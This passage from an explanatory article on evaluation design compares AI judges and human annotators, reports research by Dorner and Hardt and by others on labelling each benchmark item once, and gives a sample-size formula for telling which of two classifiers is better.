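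Anand considered only plans in which every judge scores every question. With 120 scores per system, the best of these for MT-Bench was to have four judges score the same 30 questions. His variance estimates imply that this plan can detect a difference of about 0.39 points on a five-point scale. If each of the four judges scored a separate set of 30 questions, the threshold would fall to about 0.32 points, and with eight judges scoring separate sets of 15, to about 0.27. The best plan is again to use many judges and label each item once.

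The number of judges needed also depends on the question they answer. When Anand asked judges which of two replies was better, instead of asking for a score, they agreed so closely about the systems that one judge was enough. This result comes from only 11 systems. The judges also showed a different bias, toward the reply that came first, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often in that position.

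Messing also found that when three AI judges rated 141 chatbot replies for safety, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate. He was estimating an overall rate, however. A judge that is equally strict with every chatbot distorts that rate but has much less effect on a comparison between chatbots.

AI judges can still be more consistent than human raters. On a set of article summaries, Anand measured disagreement about which systems were better, relative to the real differences between systems. It was 0.07–0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers.

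A consistent AI judge can still be wrong, and researchers often use a small set of human labels to correct AI judges' biases. Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reduction in their experiments was even smaller.

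### Building the test set

Dorner and Hardt's procedure starts with the small pilot described earlier, which should leave the designer with annotators who are right more often than not on every item. This may require sending different items to different people, such as medical questions to doctors.

If all the annotators label the same items, the pilot can also reveal rater effects, such as one human annotator being much stricter than the rest. Messing recommends this kind of pilot for AI judges.

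Dorner and Hardt recommend that, after the pilot, the designer collect one label for each of as many items as the budget allows, unless items are expensive or the designer needs an accurate error rate. The formula above implies that the work should also be spread over many annotators, a condition they do not discuss. Riley and colleagues recommend giving raters equal shares of the work, but their evidence was mixed. Equal shares made rankings more stable for German and less stable for Chinese, where translators disagreed about individual documents but largely agreed on the overall ranking.

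To decide how many items to label, designers can use Dorner and Hardt's online calculator, which gives the exact probability of picking the better classifier. For a rough estimate, let d be the share of items on which the two classifiers disagree. If label accuracy does not depend on which classifier is right, the better classifier wins about 95% of the time when the number of items is

n ≈ 2.7d / ((2q − 1)²ε²)

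With 75% accurate labels and classifiers that disagree on 20% of items, a margin of four percentage points requires about 1,350 items, and a margin of one point requires about 21,600.

Benchmarks that rank many classifiers gain even more from single labelling. Dorner and Hardt consider a budget of 1,500 labels that are 75% accurate, where the best classifier is 85% accurate and its rivals are 75% accurate. With one label per item, they can guarantee a 95% chance of finding the best of about 17 classifiers. With three labels for each of 500 items, the same guarantee covers only three classifiers.

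For datasets that already have several labels per item, Dorner and Hardt recommend releasing every annotator's labels if privacy allows. Users who have only the majority answers can't study disagreement or combine the labels in their own way. Pandita and colleagues' work suggests also releasing an anonymous identifier for each annotator. Even with one label per item, identifiers let users check whether a classifier's lead depends on a few annotators.

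Hardt has since placed the result in a broader account of benchmarking. In *The emerging science of benchmarks*, an invited talk at a machine-learning conference, Hardt (2024) included annotator errors among the topics on which research challenges "conventional wisdom". According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, his 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, addresses wider complaints, such as researchers' tendency to overfit to test sets.

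The advice to label each item only once conflicts with an older view of annotation. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2013 that many tasks have no objective right answer, so labels should record disagreement between annotators. In 2015, their list of seven myths about human annotation included the idea that one label is enough. Welty later co-wrote the studies by Homan, Pandita and their colleagues that favour many responses per item.

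Dorner and Hardt agree that one label per item is not enough to understand in detail what annotators think, but argue that it is enough for a benchmark that only compares models by test accuracy. This is fair when the majority's opinion is what matters. But a small pilot shows only how much people disagree in general. If a toxicity benchmark has one label for each of 10,000 comments, nobody can later identify the comments that divided people, or check whether a classifier consistently sides against a minority, without paying for more labels.
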